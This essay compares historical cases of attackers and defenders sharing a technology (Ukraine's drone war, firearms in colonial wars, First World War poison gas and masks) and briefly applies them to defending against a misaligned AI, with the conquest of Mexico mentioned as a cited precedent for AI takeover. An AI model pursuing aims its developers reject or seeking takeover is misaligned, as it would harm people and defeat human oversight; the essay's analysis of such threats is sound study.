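# When Defenders Adopt the Attacker's Technology: Historical Cases and What They Imply for Misaligned AI

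## What it means for attacker and defender to share a technology

Attackers and defenders often use the same technology. Both sides in the First World War had chemists who could make poison gas, and both sides in the Second had radar. A program that searches software for flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. The side that uses such a technology first usually gains an advantage, which usually shrinks once the other side has the technology too. Contests differ greatly in how quickly and how far the advantage shrinks, and in how much the defender loses in the meantime.

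In the air war over Ukraine, both attacker and defender use cheap drones. Russia sends Shaheds, long-range attack drones of an Iranian type, against Ukrainian cities and power stations, and Ukraine sends up small drones to chase and destroy them. According to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026, and Ukrainian forces destroyed 4,859 of them using aircraft, missiles and jamming as well as interceptor drones. That left about 1,600, a quarter of the total, so Russia still gained, though far less than it would have against a country with no air defense.

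A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. One that could overpower today's defenses might fail against defenders who have comparable AI, so the danger may depend on relative as well as absolute capability. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the possibility that some capabilities favor attack so strongly that having better AI than the attacker would not help defenders. For example, a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model designed.

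### Terms

European Union export law, as summarized by the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, defines dual-use items as those that can serve both civil and military purposes. Writers on security use *dual-use technology* more broadly, for anything that serves both attack and defense, or both harmful and peaceful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives tools that detect software vulnerabilities as an example. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, an *exploit* is a program or input that uses it, and a *patch* is a software change that removes it. Attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find a vulnerability, whether they want to exploit it or patch it.

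The *first mover* is the side that brings a technology into use before its opponent does, whoever invented it. Its *head start* is the time between then and the opponent's effective response. Moving first is different from striking first, because a state can be the first to field a weapon and still wait for its enemy to start the war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) leaves the advantage of striking first out of its account of the offense-defense balance.

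The *offense-defense balance* compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to stop it. In an example Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, the balance is 3:1 if a successful offensive costs $3 million against a defender who has invested $1 million. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use much the same ratio for the special case of taking territory. Usage varies, and Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves invert the ratio, so that a larger number means an easier attack. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls conditions "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, even if it isn't easier than defense, and he remarks that it almost never is.

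A *countermeasure* is a device or tactic that one side adopts to defeat a particular enemy technology, and a *counter-countermeasure* is a change that makes the technology useful again. Both appeared within months of each other in Ukraine's drone war. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor drones, which Ukraine had tried out in combat in 2025, came into mass use in the spring of 2026 and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russian launches then declined while Russia prepared a counter-countermeasure, the jet-powered Shahed. Russia launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine could stop fell again.

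*Leakage* is the share of attacks that gets through a working defense, and a *false alarm* is a harmless event that a detector reports as an attack. A defender can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other, since a more sensitive detector misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Attackers take advantage of this by causing false alarms deliberately. The Armed Forces of Ukraine note that Russia mixes decoys in with its strike drones, and a decoy that draws fire is in effect a false alarm.

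To *neutralize* a technology is to reduce the attacker's gain from it to about what it was before, measured by losses, territory or money. That standard is demanding, as the Ukrainian numbers will show. A defender can fall well short of it and still survive if the remaining damage is a *tolerable loss*, meaning one the defender can absorb repeatedly while continuing to function.

### Three kinds of sharing

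Sometimes both sides use the same tool. In the Second World War, radar on the ground showed defenders where the bombers were, and radar in a bomber showed the crew where the city was. The outcome then depends largely on who has more sets, better operators and a quicker way to act on what the screen shows. Even when both sides have the tool in equal measure, one may have an advantage because the tool suits its task better. For example, a drone can hit a power station more easily than it can hit another drone, because the power station does not move.

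Poison gas and the gas mask are different objects based on the same chemistry. A chemist who knows how a gas reacts also has a good idea of what will absorb it before it reaches the lungs, so the knowledge used to make the weapon provides most of what is needed to design a filter. Defenders don't need gas of their own to be safe, but they do have to identify the poison and get a mask to everyone in its path. If a new poison passes through the old filter, they have to do this work again.

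Missiles and interceptors both need rocket motors, guidance and fast electronics, but the interceptor is harder to build because it has to hit an object traveling at several kilometers a second rather than a city. In *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), the news outlet The New Voice of Ukraine reports that Ukraine stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November 2026, 8 percent of the total, while it stopped more than half of the jet drones. The figure is so low partly because the task is difficult and partly because Ukraine is short of interceptors that can do it. The harder task can still be feasible for a defender who can afford it. When Iran fired two hundred ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in October 2024, only a handful penetrated the defenses, according to Peter Mitchell, an American air defense officer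 writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

People confuse these situations when they argue from one case to another. The success of the gas mask is poor evidence that a missile shield will work, because the mask's designers did not have to outperform the gas shell at the shell's own task. A contest can also change from one situation to another. Ukraine could use cheap drones to intercept the propeller-driven Shahed. Russia then fitted a jet engine, which made the Shahed much faster and left the defender with the harder thing to build. Cheap interceptors are no longer enough. F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet drones that Ukraine brings down, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, and air-to-air missiles for the F-16s are in short supply.

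### Four measurements

In computer security, the offense-defense balance can refer to money spent, damage done, the power to coerce, or even the inconvenience of remembering passwords. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists these senses and doubts that a single balance is feasible or even desirable. Four separate measures let us compare contests without reducing each to one number: the length of the head start, the attacker's gain before and after the defender responds, the cost-exchange ratio, and whether the remaining loss was tolerable. The Ukrainian figures are good enough to illustrate these measures, though most come from the defending side.

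The length of an attacker's head start means little without the standard used to decide when the defender has caught up. On 6 December 2026, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put interception of jet-powered Shahed drones at 80 percent. If that counts as an effective answer, the head start lasted about six months, counting from June 2026, but if the standard is the 95 to 100 percent he gave for the older drones, it has not ended.

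Interception rates alone can easily mislead readers about the attacker's gain. Fenbert reports that Russia launched 2,730 jet drones in September and that Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of them. The Armed Forces of Ukraine report October interception rates of 66 percent for jets and 89 percent for conventional Shaheds. Together with the monthly totals, these rates imply that Russia launched about 3,900 jets that month. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts 255 jets that Ukraine did not shoot down in one week.

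| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share intercepted | Not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September (Fenbert) | 2,730 | about 55% | about 1,230 |
| October (Armed Forces of Ukraine) | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,300 |
| One week in late November (Vivdych) | about 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

At 255 a week, about 1,100 jet drones get through in a month. Between September and late November, the interception rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the number that got through fell by only about a tenth because Russia launched so many more. Ukraine had greatly improved its defense but had not neutralized the jet drone.

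The *cost-exchange ratio* is the defender's cost of stopping one more unit of attack divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives the prices: up to $50,000 for a Shahed, more than $3 million for an American Patriot interceptor missile, and about $2,500 for the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone. If every shot hits, then

- with Patriots the ratio is 3,000,000 / 50,000 = 60;
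- with Stings it is 2,500 / 50,000 = 0.05.

Some Stings miss, but Ukraine could use twenty on each Shahed before they cost as much as the Shahed. Supply is also a constraint. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Mitchell argues that this ratio should not govern what armies buy. He says they should compare the cost of an interceptor with the loss it prevents, and a $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. He is surely right about a single shot. But an attacker who can add drones more cheaply than the defender can stop them may be able to continue until the ship has no missiles left, so the exchange ratio matters again in a long contest.

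The cost of hitting a target depends on both the price of each weapon and the share that get through. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, covers attacks up to December 2024, in which about 90 percent of Shaheds failed to reach their targets. At an assumed $35,000 per drone, Russia paid $35,000 / 0.10 = $350,000 for each target it struck. That was still cheaper than using its most cost-effective missile, the Kh-22, which cost around $1 million per target even though nearly 95 percent of those missiles arrived.

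Whether the remaining loss is tolerable depends on how fast the defender can recover. Suppose an attacker sends 40 drones a week against a country's 100 electrical substations, each drone that gets through disables one, and crews can repair 6 a week. If 10 percent of the drones get through, the country loses 4 substations a week and crews can keep up indefinitely. If 20 percent get through, it loses 8 a week, 2 more than crews can repair, and has no working substation left after 50 weeks.

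The damage from each hit matters as much. Mitchell calculates that if 10 percent of Iran's two hundred missiles had reached Israeli cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded in crowded streets. Israel could have survived that night and others like it, but the same number of nuclear warheads would have destroyed the country. Losses are tolerable in this sense if the country continues to function, as Ukraine does, even though its people suffer badly. Drapatyi called the 20 percent of jet drones that still get through "a bloody awful situation", and the United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in Ukraine in October 2026 than in October 2025, as Fenbert reports.

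### Which cases people remember

Well-known cases are a biased sample. Historians and engineers like stories in which a new weapon dominates until somebody finds a counter. They write fewer books about contests in which the counter never came, or came so early that nobody noticed the threat. Surviving societies also write most of the histories, and peoples destroyed by a new weapon left few witnesses to record what they had tried.

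The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 societies face a new weapon, and 30 find a defense while 70 collapse. If historians write about 20 of the 30 and only 10 of the 70, defenders will appear to have succeeded in two-thirds of cases, when the true rate was 30%.

Some of the bias runs the other way and makes defenders look weaker than they were. Mitchell points out that a strong air defense keeps enemy bombers from coming at all. Defenses that prevent attacks in this way are missing from the record of battles. There is no good way to work out the net effect of these errors. Historical cases are therefore much better evidence of how defenders found an answer to an attack, and what they gave up to get it, than of how often defenders find one. The colonial wars of the nineteenth century partly correct the survivors' version, because many of the defenders in them acquired firearms and lost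 anyway.

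## Firearms in colonial wars up to 1898

### Omdurman, 1898

On 2 September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener destroyed the army of the Mahdist state outside its capital, Omdurman, in Sudan. Followers of a religious leader, the Mahdi, had driven Egypt's forces out of most of the country in the 1880s. His successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, brought between 35,000 and 50,000 men to the battle. According to HistoryNet, Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops. The Mahdists charged first that morning, but they were the defenders in the war because Kitchener had come to take their country.

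The Mahdists at Omdurman had perhaps 15,000 rifles, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, and the rest of their men carried spears and swords. Kitchener had about 20 Maxim guns (the first fully automatic machine guns), artillery, gunboats on the Nile, and a railway that he had built as he advanced. His artillery opened fire at 3,000 yards. Churchill, who fought in the battle as a young officer, writes in *The River War* that the first attack, by about 14,000 men, stopped some 800 yards from the British division. The attackers got within 300 yards of Kitchener's Sudanese troops, who had only the older, single-shot Martini-Henry rifle. According to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*, even the Martini-Henry pinned down attacks at 500 yards, well beyond the effective range of the Khalifa's best-armed troops. The Mahdists' rifles were therefore hardly more dangerous than their spears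 for most of the charge.

Churchill counted more than 9,000 Mahdist dead at Omdurman, EBSCO gives 10,000, and other estimates reach 12,000. The Anglo-Egyptian army lost 48 men, or one for roughly every 190 to 250 Mahdists killed.

The gap had widened since Abu Klea in 1885, where a British column killed about 1,100 Mahdists and lost 74 men, a ratio of 15 to 1. By 1898 the British infantry had magazine rifles and more machine guns, while many of the Khalifa's men still carried outdated weapons. The Mahdists had taken much of their arsenal from beaten enemies, including a large store of guns and ammunition at El Obeid in January 1883, as World History Encyclopedia's *Mahdist War* reports. Capture can arm a rebellion quickly, but an army that depends on it gets only the models and cartridges its enemies happen to lose, and gets no more once it stops winning.

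Better tactics might have helped. Churchill thought the Khalifa's plan was ingenious except for "an extraordinary miscalculation of the power of modern weapons". In the second phase of the battle, two large attacks that should have struck together came one after the other. The later one got within 100 yards of a brigade whose men had barely three rounds each. Churchill believed a simultaneous attack would have left that brigade in an almost hopeless position, though he doubted it would have changed the result.

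Kitchener and his generals were more worried about fighting in the city of Omdurman than about meeting the Khalifa on an open plain in daylight, as they had done. They hurried to occupy the city before the Mahdist army could get back there, since fighting among houses would have taken away much of their advantage in range. The Khalifa's state had still found no effective way to counter Anglo-Egyptian firepower when he died in a last battle in November 1899, in which the Anglo-Egyptian side lost three men.

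### Adwa, 1896

Ethiopia, Sudan's neighbor, had defeated a European army two and a half years earlier. Italy claimed that an 1889 treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate. The Amharic text contained no such provision, and Emperor Menelik II renounced the treaty. On 1 March 1896, between 14,500 and 17,800 troops under Italian command advanced on his army of 73,000 to 100,000 near the town of Adwa.

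*The Battle of Adwa* (Milkias and Metaferia, 2005) reports that the Ethiopians had some 70,000 rifles and 40 cannon, against 56 Italian cannon. About 20,000 of Menelik's men had no gun. United Nations University's *Firearms in rural and traditional Ethiopia and human rights* gives a higher figure of 100,000 to 110,000 rifles. The Italians had better and more uniform rifles, but the Ethiopians had enough breech-loaders (guns that load quickly from the rear of the barrel) to fight at the same ranges.

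Most estimates put the dead on the Italian side at around 6,000, many of them Eritrean recruits, and the Ethiopian dead at between 3,900 and 7,000. Waktola reports that nearly 43 percent of the Italian force was killed, wounded or missing. Milkias and Metaferia's total of 14,600 dead on the Italian side is hard to believe because, together with the 1,865 prisoners they count, it would leave at most 1,300 men to make the long retreat they describe.

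Menelik had spent about thirty years collecting these weapons. He began in Shewa, the region he ruled before he became emperor, with what the historian Richard Caulk called a "diplomacy of commerce". According to allAfrica, an inland ruler had to find a seller, get the guns to a Red Sea port despite arms embargoes, and send them by caravan across hostile lowlands and up the escarpment. Menelik did this by dealing with countries that distrusted one another. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* lists Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy among his suppliers. Russia sent Berdan rifles to support a fellow Orthodox country, and France sent Gras rifles to hinder Italy, according to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*.

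Italy helped arm Menelik. Before he took the throne, it agreed to give him 5,000 Remington rifles if he stayed neutral in a war between Italy and his overlord, Emperor Yohannes. In a later deal, he received 10,000 rifles and 400,000 cartridges in exchange for accepting Italy's occupation of land near the port of Massawa. Milkias and Metaferia hold him partly responsible for the loss of what became Eritrea. Italy later invaded Ethiopia from this territory.

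Ethiopia succeeded in arming itself by buying weapons, after an earlier attempt to make them had failed. Emperor Tewodros forced European missionaries to cast cannon for him in the 1860s, but the largest burst on its first shot when a British expedition attacked his fortress in 1868. Menelik's Swiss adviser, Alfred Ilg, set up an ammunition factory in Addis Ababa, which African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* describes as his most important contribution. But the Ethiopians who fought at Adwa made none of their own rifles and very little of their powder.

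Guns alone do not explain the victory. In January 1895 Ras Mengesha, the ruler of Tigray in the north, fought a force of about 3,900 under Italian command at Coatit. He had 12,000 men with rifles and 7,000 with swords and spears, but about 1,500 of them died, against 95 on the Italian side, and he had nearly run out of ammunition by the end. The next year Menelik brought a much larger army, with artillery. The Italians also made a serious mistake when one of their brigades advanced too far and fought out of reach of the others.

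The Ethiopians exploited this with a tactic called *afena*. When the first shells hit their close formations, they spread out, sent men around both flanks under cover of the broken ground, and attacked from all sides at short range. Their quick-firing Hotchkiss guns silenced the isolated brigade's artillery, and its general surrendered before noon. The rest of the Italian army collapsed in turn. In October Italy signed a treaty that recognized Ethiopia's full independence, though it kept Eritrea.

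### Māori muskets and the defense of Gate Pā, 1864

The Māori of New Zealand also bought their first guns, paying European traders in flax fiber and food. The Ngāpuhi, a northern people, had the most muskets at first and sent war parties as far south as Cook Strait. Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, notes that they enslaved captives to produce goods to trade for more muskets. Threatened tribes sought muskets of their own and caught up, but only after a generation of killing. Watters, in *Musket Wars*, puts the deaths in these wars, from the 1810s to the 1830s, in the tens of thousands.

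The Māori had muskets but could not buy artillery to match the British, so they changed their fortified villages, or *pā*, to withstand shelling. At Ōhaeawai in 1845, about 250 defenders killed at least 40 attackers and lost about ten men killed or wounded. Pene Taka Tuaia, who is said to have learned military engineering in that war, later designed the fort at Pukehinahina, which the British called Gate Pā. According to NZHistory, its main redoubt was only about 80 meters long and 18 wide. The defenders roofed its trenches with timber and earth and dug many small bunkers so that one shell could not kill many people. A light fence concealed the strength of the smaller redoubt beside the main one.

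General Duncan Cameron attacked Gate Pā on 29 April 1864 with 1,700 men. He had 17 artillery pieces, according to Scoop's *150 years since the Battle of Gate Pā*. The guns fired for eight hours and killed at most 15 people. Seeing no sign of life, Cameron sent 300 men through a breach, with 300 more behind them. Māori hidden in the trenches shot them at close range, some from below, and the attackers fled. The British lost 35 dead and 75 wounded.

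Simons's *Overview* puts the small garrison at about 230, but Prickett's *Maori Casualties at Pukehinahina (Gate Pa), 29 April 1864* prefers a wounded prisoner's figure of under 200. Estimates of Māori deaths run from 20 to 45, and Prickett thinks 30 is the most likely. If he is right on both counts, at least 15 percent of the defenders died, compared with 2 percent of the British force. The Māori won the battle, but they could not sustain many victories with losses at that rate.

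The British could not sustain many more assaults like the one on Gate Pā, and Cameron never again made a frontal attack on such a fort. The British responded by attacking before the Māori had finished digging. On 21 June, seven weeks after Gate Pā, they caught its defenders and their allies in half-dug trenches at Te Ranga. Keenan (2016), in *New Zealand Wars*, counts more than 100 Māori killed there, including Rāwiri Puhirake, who had led the defense of Gate Pā. Unsettling, a newsletter on New Zealand history, describes the sweeping loss of Māori land that followed.

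### Cortés and the Aztec Empire, 1519–1521

The Spanish conquest of Mexico, which some writers cite as a precedent for AI takeover, is a poor test of how much weapons matter because so much else happened at once. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 and entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, that November. In the summer of 1520 its people drove him out and killed hundreds of his men, although he had steel swords, horses and cannon throughout. He returned and besieged the city from May 1521 until he took it in August.

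By then he had far more local support. Estimates of his Indigenous allies at the siege run from 50,000 to 200,000, against at most about 1,400 Spanish infantry and cavalry, so the allies made up at least 97 percent of the army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state surrounded by Aztec territory that had fought the Aztecs for generations. The Tlaxcalans later stressed their own part in a large painted history, because they wanted privileges from the Spanish crown. Spanish accounts tend to understate the allies' part.

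Steel blades and armor gave each Spaniard a large advantage in hand-to-hand fighting. Horses were most useful on open ground, where riders could break up a formation or run down fleeing men. They were much less useful on the causeways and in the streets of the Aztec capital, which stood in a lake. Cortés had 13 small sailing ships built, which helped cut off the city's food and water. Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers, recalled that the Aztecs adapted by fixing captured Spanish swords to long poles to use against horsemen. They had no supplier for more swords.

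Smallpox reached the Aztecs in 1520 and killed their new ruler, Cuitláhuac, during the war. It also killed Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan ruler allied with Cortés. The epidemic weakened both sides but affected few Spaniards, most of whom had probably been exposed to the disease in childhood.

Historians still disagree about how much technology, disease and native disunity each contributed to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasizes disease, native disunity and steel, and gives guns and horses a smaller part. Camilla Townsend has argued that technology deserves more weight than many recent accounts allow. Francis Brooks questioned in 1993 whether the smallpox epidemic of 1520 was as catastrophic as usually described, and Robert McCaa defended the older view two years later. Cortés's defeat in 1520 seems to show the weapons' limits,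 since they got him into Tenochtitlan but could not keep him there without a large allied army.

### Suppliers, time and unity

The number of defenders who died for each invader gives a rough measure of how far the defenders had closed the gap.

| Battle | Defenders killed for each invader killed |
|---|---|
| Gate Pā, 1864 | about 0.9 |
| Abu Klea, 1885 | about 15 |
| Coatit, 1895 | about 16 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
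| Omdurman, 1898 | 190 to 250 |

Access to suppliers explains much of the difference between the outcomes at Adwa and Omdurman. Menelik could buy from several rival powers, and some of them wanted Italy to fail. The Khalifa had no comparable patron, and his enemies controlled Egypt and the lower Nile. Before Adwa, Menelik ordered another 100,000 rifles and 10 million cartridges from Hamburg, but the German government blocked the sale. He won without them because he had started buying early and from more than one seller.

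Time by itself mattered less than whether defenders had something useful to buy or build with it. The Aztecs had only two and a half years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital, too little to learn to make steel or breed horses. The Mahdists had fifteen years between El Obeid and Omdurman but fell further behind. The Māori used the nineteen years after Ōhaeawai to improve a fortification design they could build with their own labor and materials.

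The role of political unity is harder to judge, since a ruler with many guns can also compel unity. Italy had tried for years, with some success, to turn Ethiopia's nobles against one another. Ras Mengesha, for example, once sought British help against Menelik, but he fought beside Menelik at Adwa, and about 2,000 men whom Italy had armed changed sides before the battle. In Mexico and New Zealand, by contrast, the invaders recruited allies among the defenders' neighbors. Ethiopia and the Mahdist state, both under threat from Europe, fought each other, and Emperor Yohannes died in battle against the Mahdists in 1889.

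Ethiopia's unity did not produce a modern military system. In *Firearms and princely power in Ethiopia in the nineteenth century*, Caulk (1972) found that buying breech-loaders did not lead to a European-style army, and that rifles spread widely enough among regional lords to reinforce the old fragmentation of power. Ethiopia also still had to import its weapons. When Italy invaded again in 1935, the arms-making powers had reimposed an embargo, and the Italians brought tanks, aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia had fielded 40 cannon against Italy's 56 at Adwa, but had only 18 field guns against 280 at Amba Aradam in February 1936.

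## Poison gas and gas masks, 1915–1918

### Ypres, 22 April 1915

Germany made the first large attack with a lethal gas on 22 April 1915 near Ypres, Belgium, twenty years before Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia. Germany's enemies had chemists and factories of their own. The Germans used 1,600 large and 4,130 small cylinders holding 168 tons of chlorine, a gas that damages the lungs (Heller, 1984, *Chemical Warfare in World War 1*). The wind carried the cloud into the trenches of two French divisions, one of them Algerian, whose men had no protection. Both divisions collapsed, leaving a gap in the line about 6 kilometers wide.

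The Germans took about 1,800 prisoners and 50 guns, but they had no reserves to send through the gap. Their high command had treated the attack as an experiment, and partly as a diversion while it moved troops to the Eastern Front. The infantry who followed the cloud had only cotton pads tied over their faces. Once they saw what the gas had done, Heller writes, they did not want to go any farther that night, and Canadian and French troops had time to form a thin new line.

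Nobody knows how many people the cloud killed. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) puts the number between 800 and 1,400 and attributes the familiar figure of 5,000 to Allied propaganda. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) gives more than 1,000 dead and about 4,000 wounded. The Germans reported finding few bodies in the French trenches, and one of their officers said that most of the French had run away, so the gap in the French line probably opened more because soldiers fled in panic than because the gas poisoned them.

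At least two German deserters warned the French of the coming gas attack and showed them simple gas masks. But Allied officers expected the gas to have little effect, because Germany's earlier chemical weapons had failed. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at troops near Neuve-Chapelle, who did not notice it. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells in Poland, where the cold kept the chemical from vaporizing. The officers' disbelief, as well as the work of German chemists, gave Germany its head start at Ypres.

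### From wet cloth to a filter box

When the Germans released more chlorine two days later, Canadian troops held most of their line with improvised protection over their mouths and noses. Soon the British had pads soaked in neutralizing solutions, or in urine if they had nothing better. Jones credits the pads with helping to defeat nine further chlorine attacks in the month-long battle. Heller reports that the Germans gained only a few hundred yards in the later attacks, but that the defenders suffered more than 5,900 casualties, nearly twice as many as the attackers. The first countermeasures evidently did more to help the defenders hold ground than to prevent casualties.

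Chlorine was easy to defend against. Soldiers could see and smell it, and chemists identified it almost at once. It also reacts readily with several cheap chemicals, so a wet cloth containing one of them can remove much of the gas before it reaches the lungs. In May the British army issued a pad tied on with black veiling. By July, according to Fitzgerald, it had the "hypo helmet", a chemically treated hood with a window.

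Phosgene, the next important gas, was more toxic and much harder to notice. British intelligence learned in the autumn of 1915 that Germany planned to use it, and the Russians told the British which solution would block it. According to 1914-1918-online, British soldiers already had the P helmet, a hood treated with a new solution, when Germany attacked with phosgene at Ypres in December. This time, Germany had no head start before the British had an effective defence.

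But the new hood could not withstand dense clouds. In five German cloud attacks between December 1915 and August 1916, the British recorded 4,204 gas casualties, of whom 1,008 died. Eleven percent of casualties died in the first attack and 46 percent in the last, which came while one unit was relieving another and the trenches were crowded.

A soaked hood had a deeper weakness: it protected only against gases that its solution neutralized. By July 1915 British chemists were considering a list of possible gases that at one point grew to more than 70, according to Jones, in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*. Harrison, a pharmacist, and a small team put layers of protective material into a box, at first an adapted army water bottle, and connected it to a facepiece. If the enemy introduced a new gas, the army could change the contents of the box and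 keep the rest of the mask and the drill soldiers had learned for putting it on.

Developing the respirator took far longer than making soaked cloth masks. The filter material kept crumbling into a dust that choked the wearer, and Harrison needed about fifty attempts to find a version that was both hard enough and effective. He and his colleagues tested gases on themselves, often until they lost consciousness. Artillerymen and machine gunners received 200,000 large box respirators between February and June 1916. The army began issuing the Small Box Respirator to everyone that August, and by January 1917, 21 months after Ypres, every British soldier at the front had one.

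Attackers could also use only a small fraction of the known poisons. Heller reports that chemists on the two sides investigated over 3,000 substances, but armies used only 30 in combat, and only about a dozen did what their users wanted. A war gas had to be available in bulk, keep in storage and remain dangerous on the battlefield. A filter that could stop a few families of chemicals therefore protected against most of the real threats. In 1917 Germany introduced Blue Cross, a fine dust meant to pass through filters and make men sneeze until they tore off their masks. It had done well in German trials, but the British and French judged it a failure in battle.

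### Attackers needed masks too

Soldiers who advance behind a gas cloud have to breathe the same air as their enemies, so the Germans had to give their own men some protection before attacking at Ypres. That is why deserters had masks to show the French. The first British, French and Russian masks looked much like the German one. The German mask was not very good, since Germany had made little effort to develop an efficient one before Ypres and did not begin issuing a proper respirator until late 1915. Jones reports that on one occasion on the Eastern Front, German gas injured 1,450 German soldiers and killed 138 of them.

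The British had the same trouble when they retaliated at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. German planners had believed Allied industry could not support a gas attack, but Britain managed one in five months, with 150 tons of chlorine. Its commander in France had argued his troops' morale would suffer if they had no gas of their own. The cloud reached the German trenches on the right of the attack and helped two divisions advance, but on the left the wind failed and some of the gas drifted back over the men waiting to attack. British gas caused 2,639 British casualties in the first three days, though only seven died, and Jones thinks two-thirds were more frightened than badly hurt.

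Accounts of how the gas affected the Germans at Loos differ. Jones writes that all the Germans had masks and that nobody reported a German death from gas. Heller, citing the war diary of the German Sixth Army, describes masks that broke down as the gas lingered, and units that could no longer resist. Officers could not shout orders loudly enough through their masks. Both accounts may be right, since a mask can keep a soldier alive while his company falls into confusion. The British did not break through, and they lost 59,000 men in three weeks.

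Gas gave the attacker some advantage even when masks stopped all of it, because masks were a burden to wear. Both armies learned to exploit this by firing gas shells to keep opponents masked for hours, especially gunners, who then fired more slowly and less accurately. Gas also disabled the horses that brought up the ammunition. "The mask makes you feel only half a man," wrote a British officer whom Fitzgerald quotes. After the British attack at Arras in April 1917, a German general reported that his men's respirators protected them completely, but that wearing them for long hours had badly weakened the men's resistance.

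### Mustard gas

On the night of 12 July 1917, German artillery bombarded the British at Ypres with mustard gas, which is an oily liquid. Heller writes that soldiers who saw the shells burst felt nothing, assumed that the Germans were bluffing, and left their masks off. Hours later their eyes and throats began to hurt, and then their skin blistered. Medical stations near the front admitted 2,143 men after this bombardment, and 95 died. According to German reports, the British guns hardly fired for two days.

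The Small Box Respirator could still protect a soldier's eyes and lungs, but mustard gas soaked through his woolen uniform and stayed on the ground for days. Stack, Coombs and Rolfe (1920), in an article excerpted in *Wisdom from the past*, examined 67 of the early patients and found that 53 had used their gas helmets. In an article reprinted by the Western Front Association (2022), Edgar Jones of King's College London writes that researchers found a thick suit treated with oils and resins would stop the liquid, but it was too hot for a fully equipped soldier to march and fight in. The American army gave such suits to medics and gunners, while the British infantry had nothing comparable.

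Carelessness also played a part, because men found it hard to keep a mask on when they could barely smell gas. In March 1918 C. G. Douglas, a British medical officer, collected accounts from 384 men injured during two nights of shelling. Nearly 15 percent had not worn a mask, and 44 percent had taken theirs off at intervals. Some had good reasons. For example, a telephone operator had to speak, and a medical officer was treating the wounded.

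Long-range shells had kept gas away from the troops who fired it, but mustard gas contaminated the ground, so attackers could not safely occupy it. When the Germans drenched Armentières with it in April 1918, the British left, and the Germans could not enter for two weeks. Mustard gas was therefore especially useful for holding ground or protecting flanks. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas program, is said to have warned that Germany should use it only if it was certain to win within a year, because after that the Allies would have their own and Germany would not have enough cloth to replace contaminated uniforms.

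### Deaths and injuries

Death rates among gas casualties varied enormously with the gas, the mask and the army.

| Army and period | Gas casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, five cloud attacks, December 1915 to August 1916 | 4,204 | 1,008 | 24% |
| British, 1915–1917 | 71,942 | 3,226 | 4.5% |
| British, 1918 | 113,764 | 2,673 | 2.3% |
| American, whole war | 70,522 | 1,221 | 1.7% |
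| Russian, one attack in 1917 | 8,892 | 1,101 | 12% |

Masks account for only part of the low death rates among gas casualties in 1918. Mustard gas killed only about 2.5 percent of its British casualties, so the average would have fallen as it replaced chlorine and phosgene even if masks had not improved. Doctors had also learned to give oxygen and to stop drawing blood from patients whose pulse was already weak. Still, the Western Front Association's article reports that phosgene fired in shells, mostly at men with better masks, killed a much smaller share of its casualties than the earlier gas clouds had.

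Russia's losses show what happened to an army without good masks. In May 1915 a chlorine attack near Bolimów, in Poland, killed 6,000 Russians according to Heller, about as many as gas killed in the British army during the whole war. The next month two Siberian regiments suffered roughly 9,000 gas casualties, or 90 percent of their strength. Historians dispute the Russian numbers but accept that the losses were heavy. Russian chemists understood the problem well enough to have given the British the solution that stopped phosgene, but their army lacked the industry and administration to supply soldiers with effective masks and train them in their use. In September 1917, when German gas shells fell on Russian batteries near Riga, the gunners abandoned their guns.

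Totals for the war are correspondingly uncertain. Fitzgerald gives 1.3 million gas casualties and about 90,000 deaths, while Jones estimates half a million casualties and 18,000 deaths. 1914-1918-online counts 496,000 casualties in the four countries with dependable data. Russia is not one of them, and its poor records probably account for much of the difference between the estimates.

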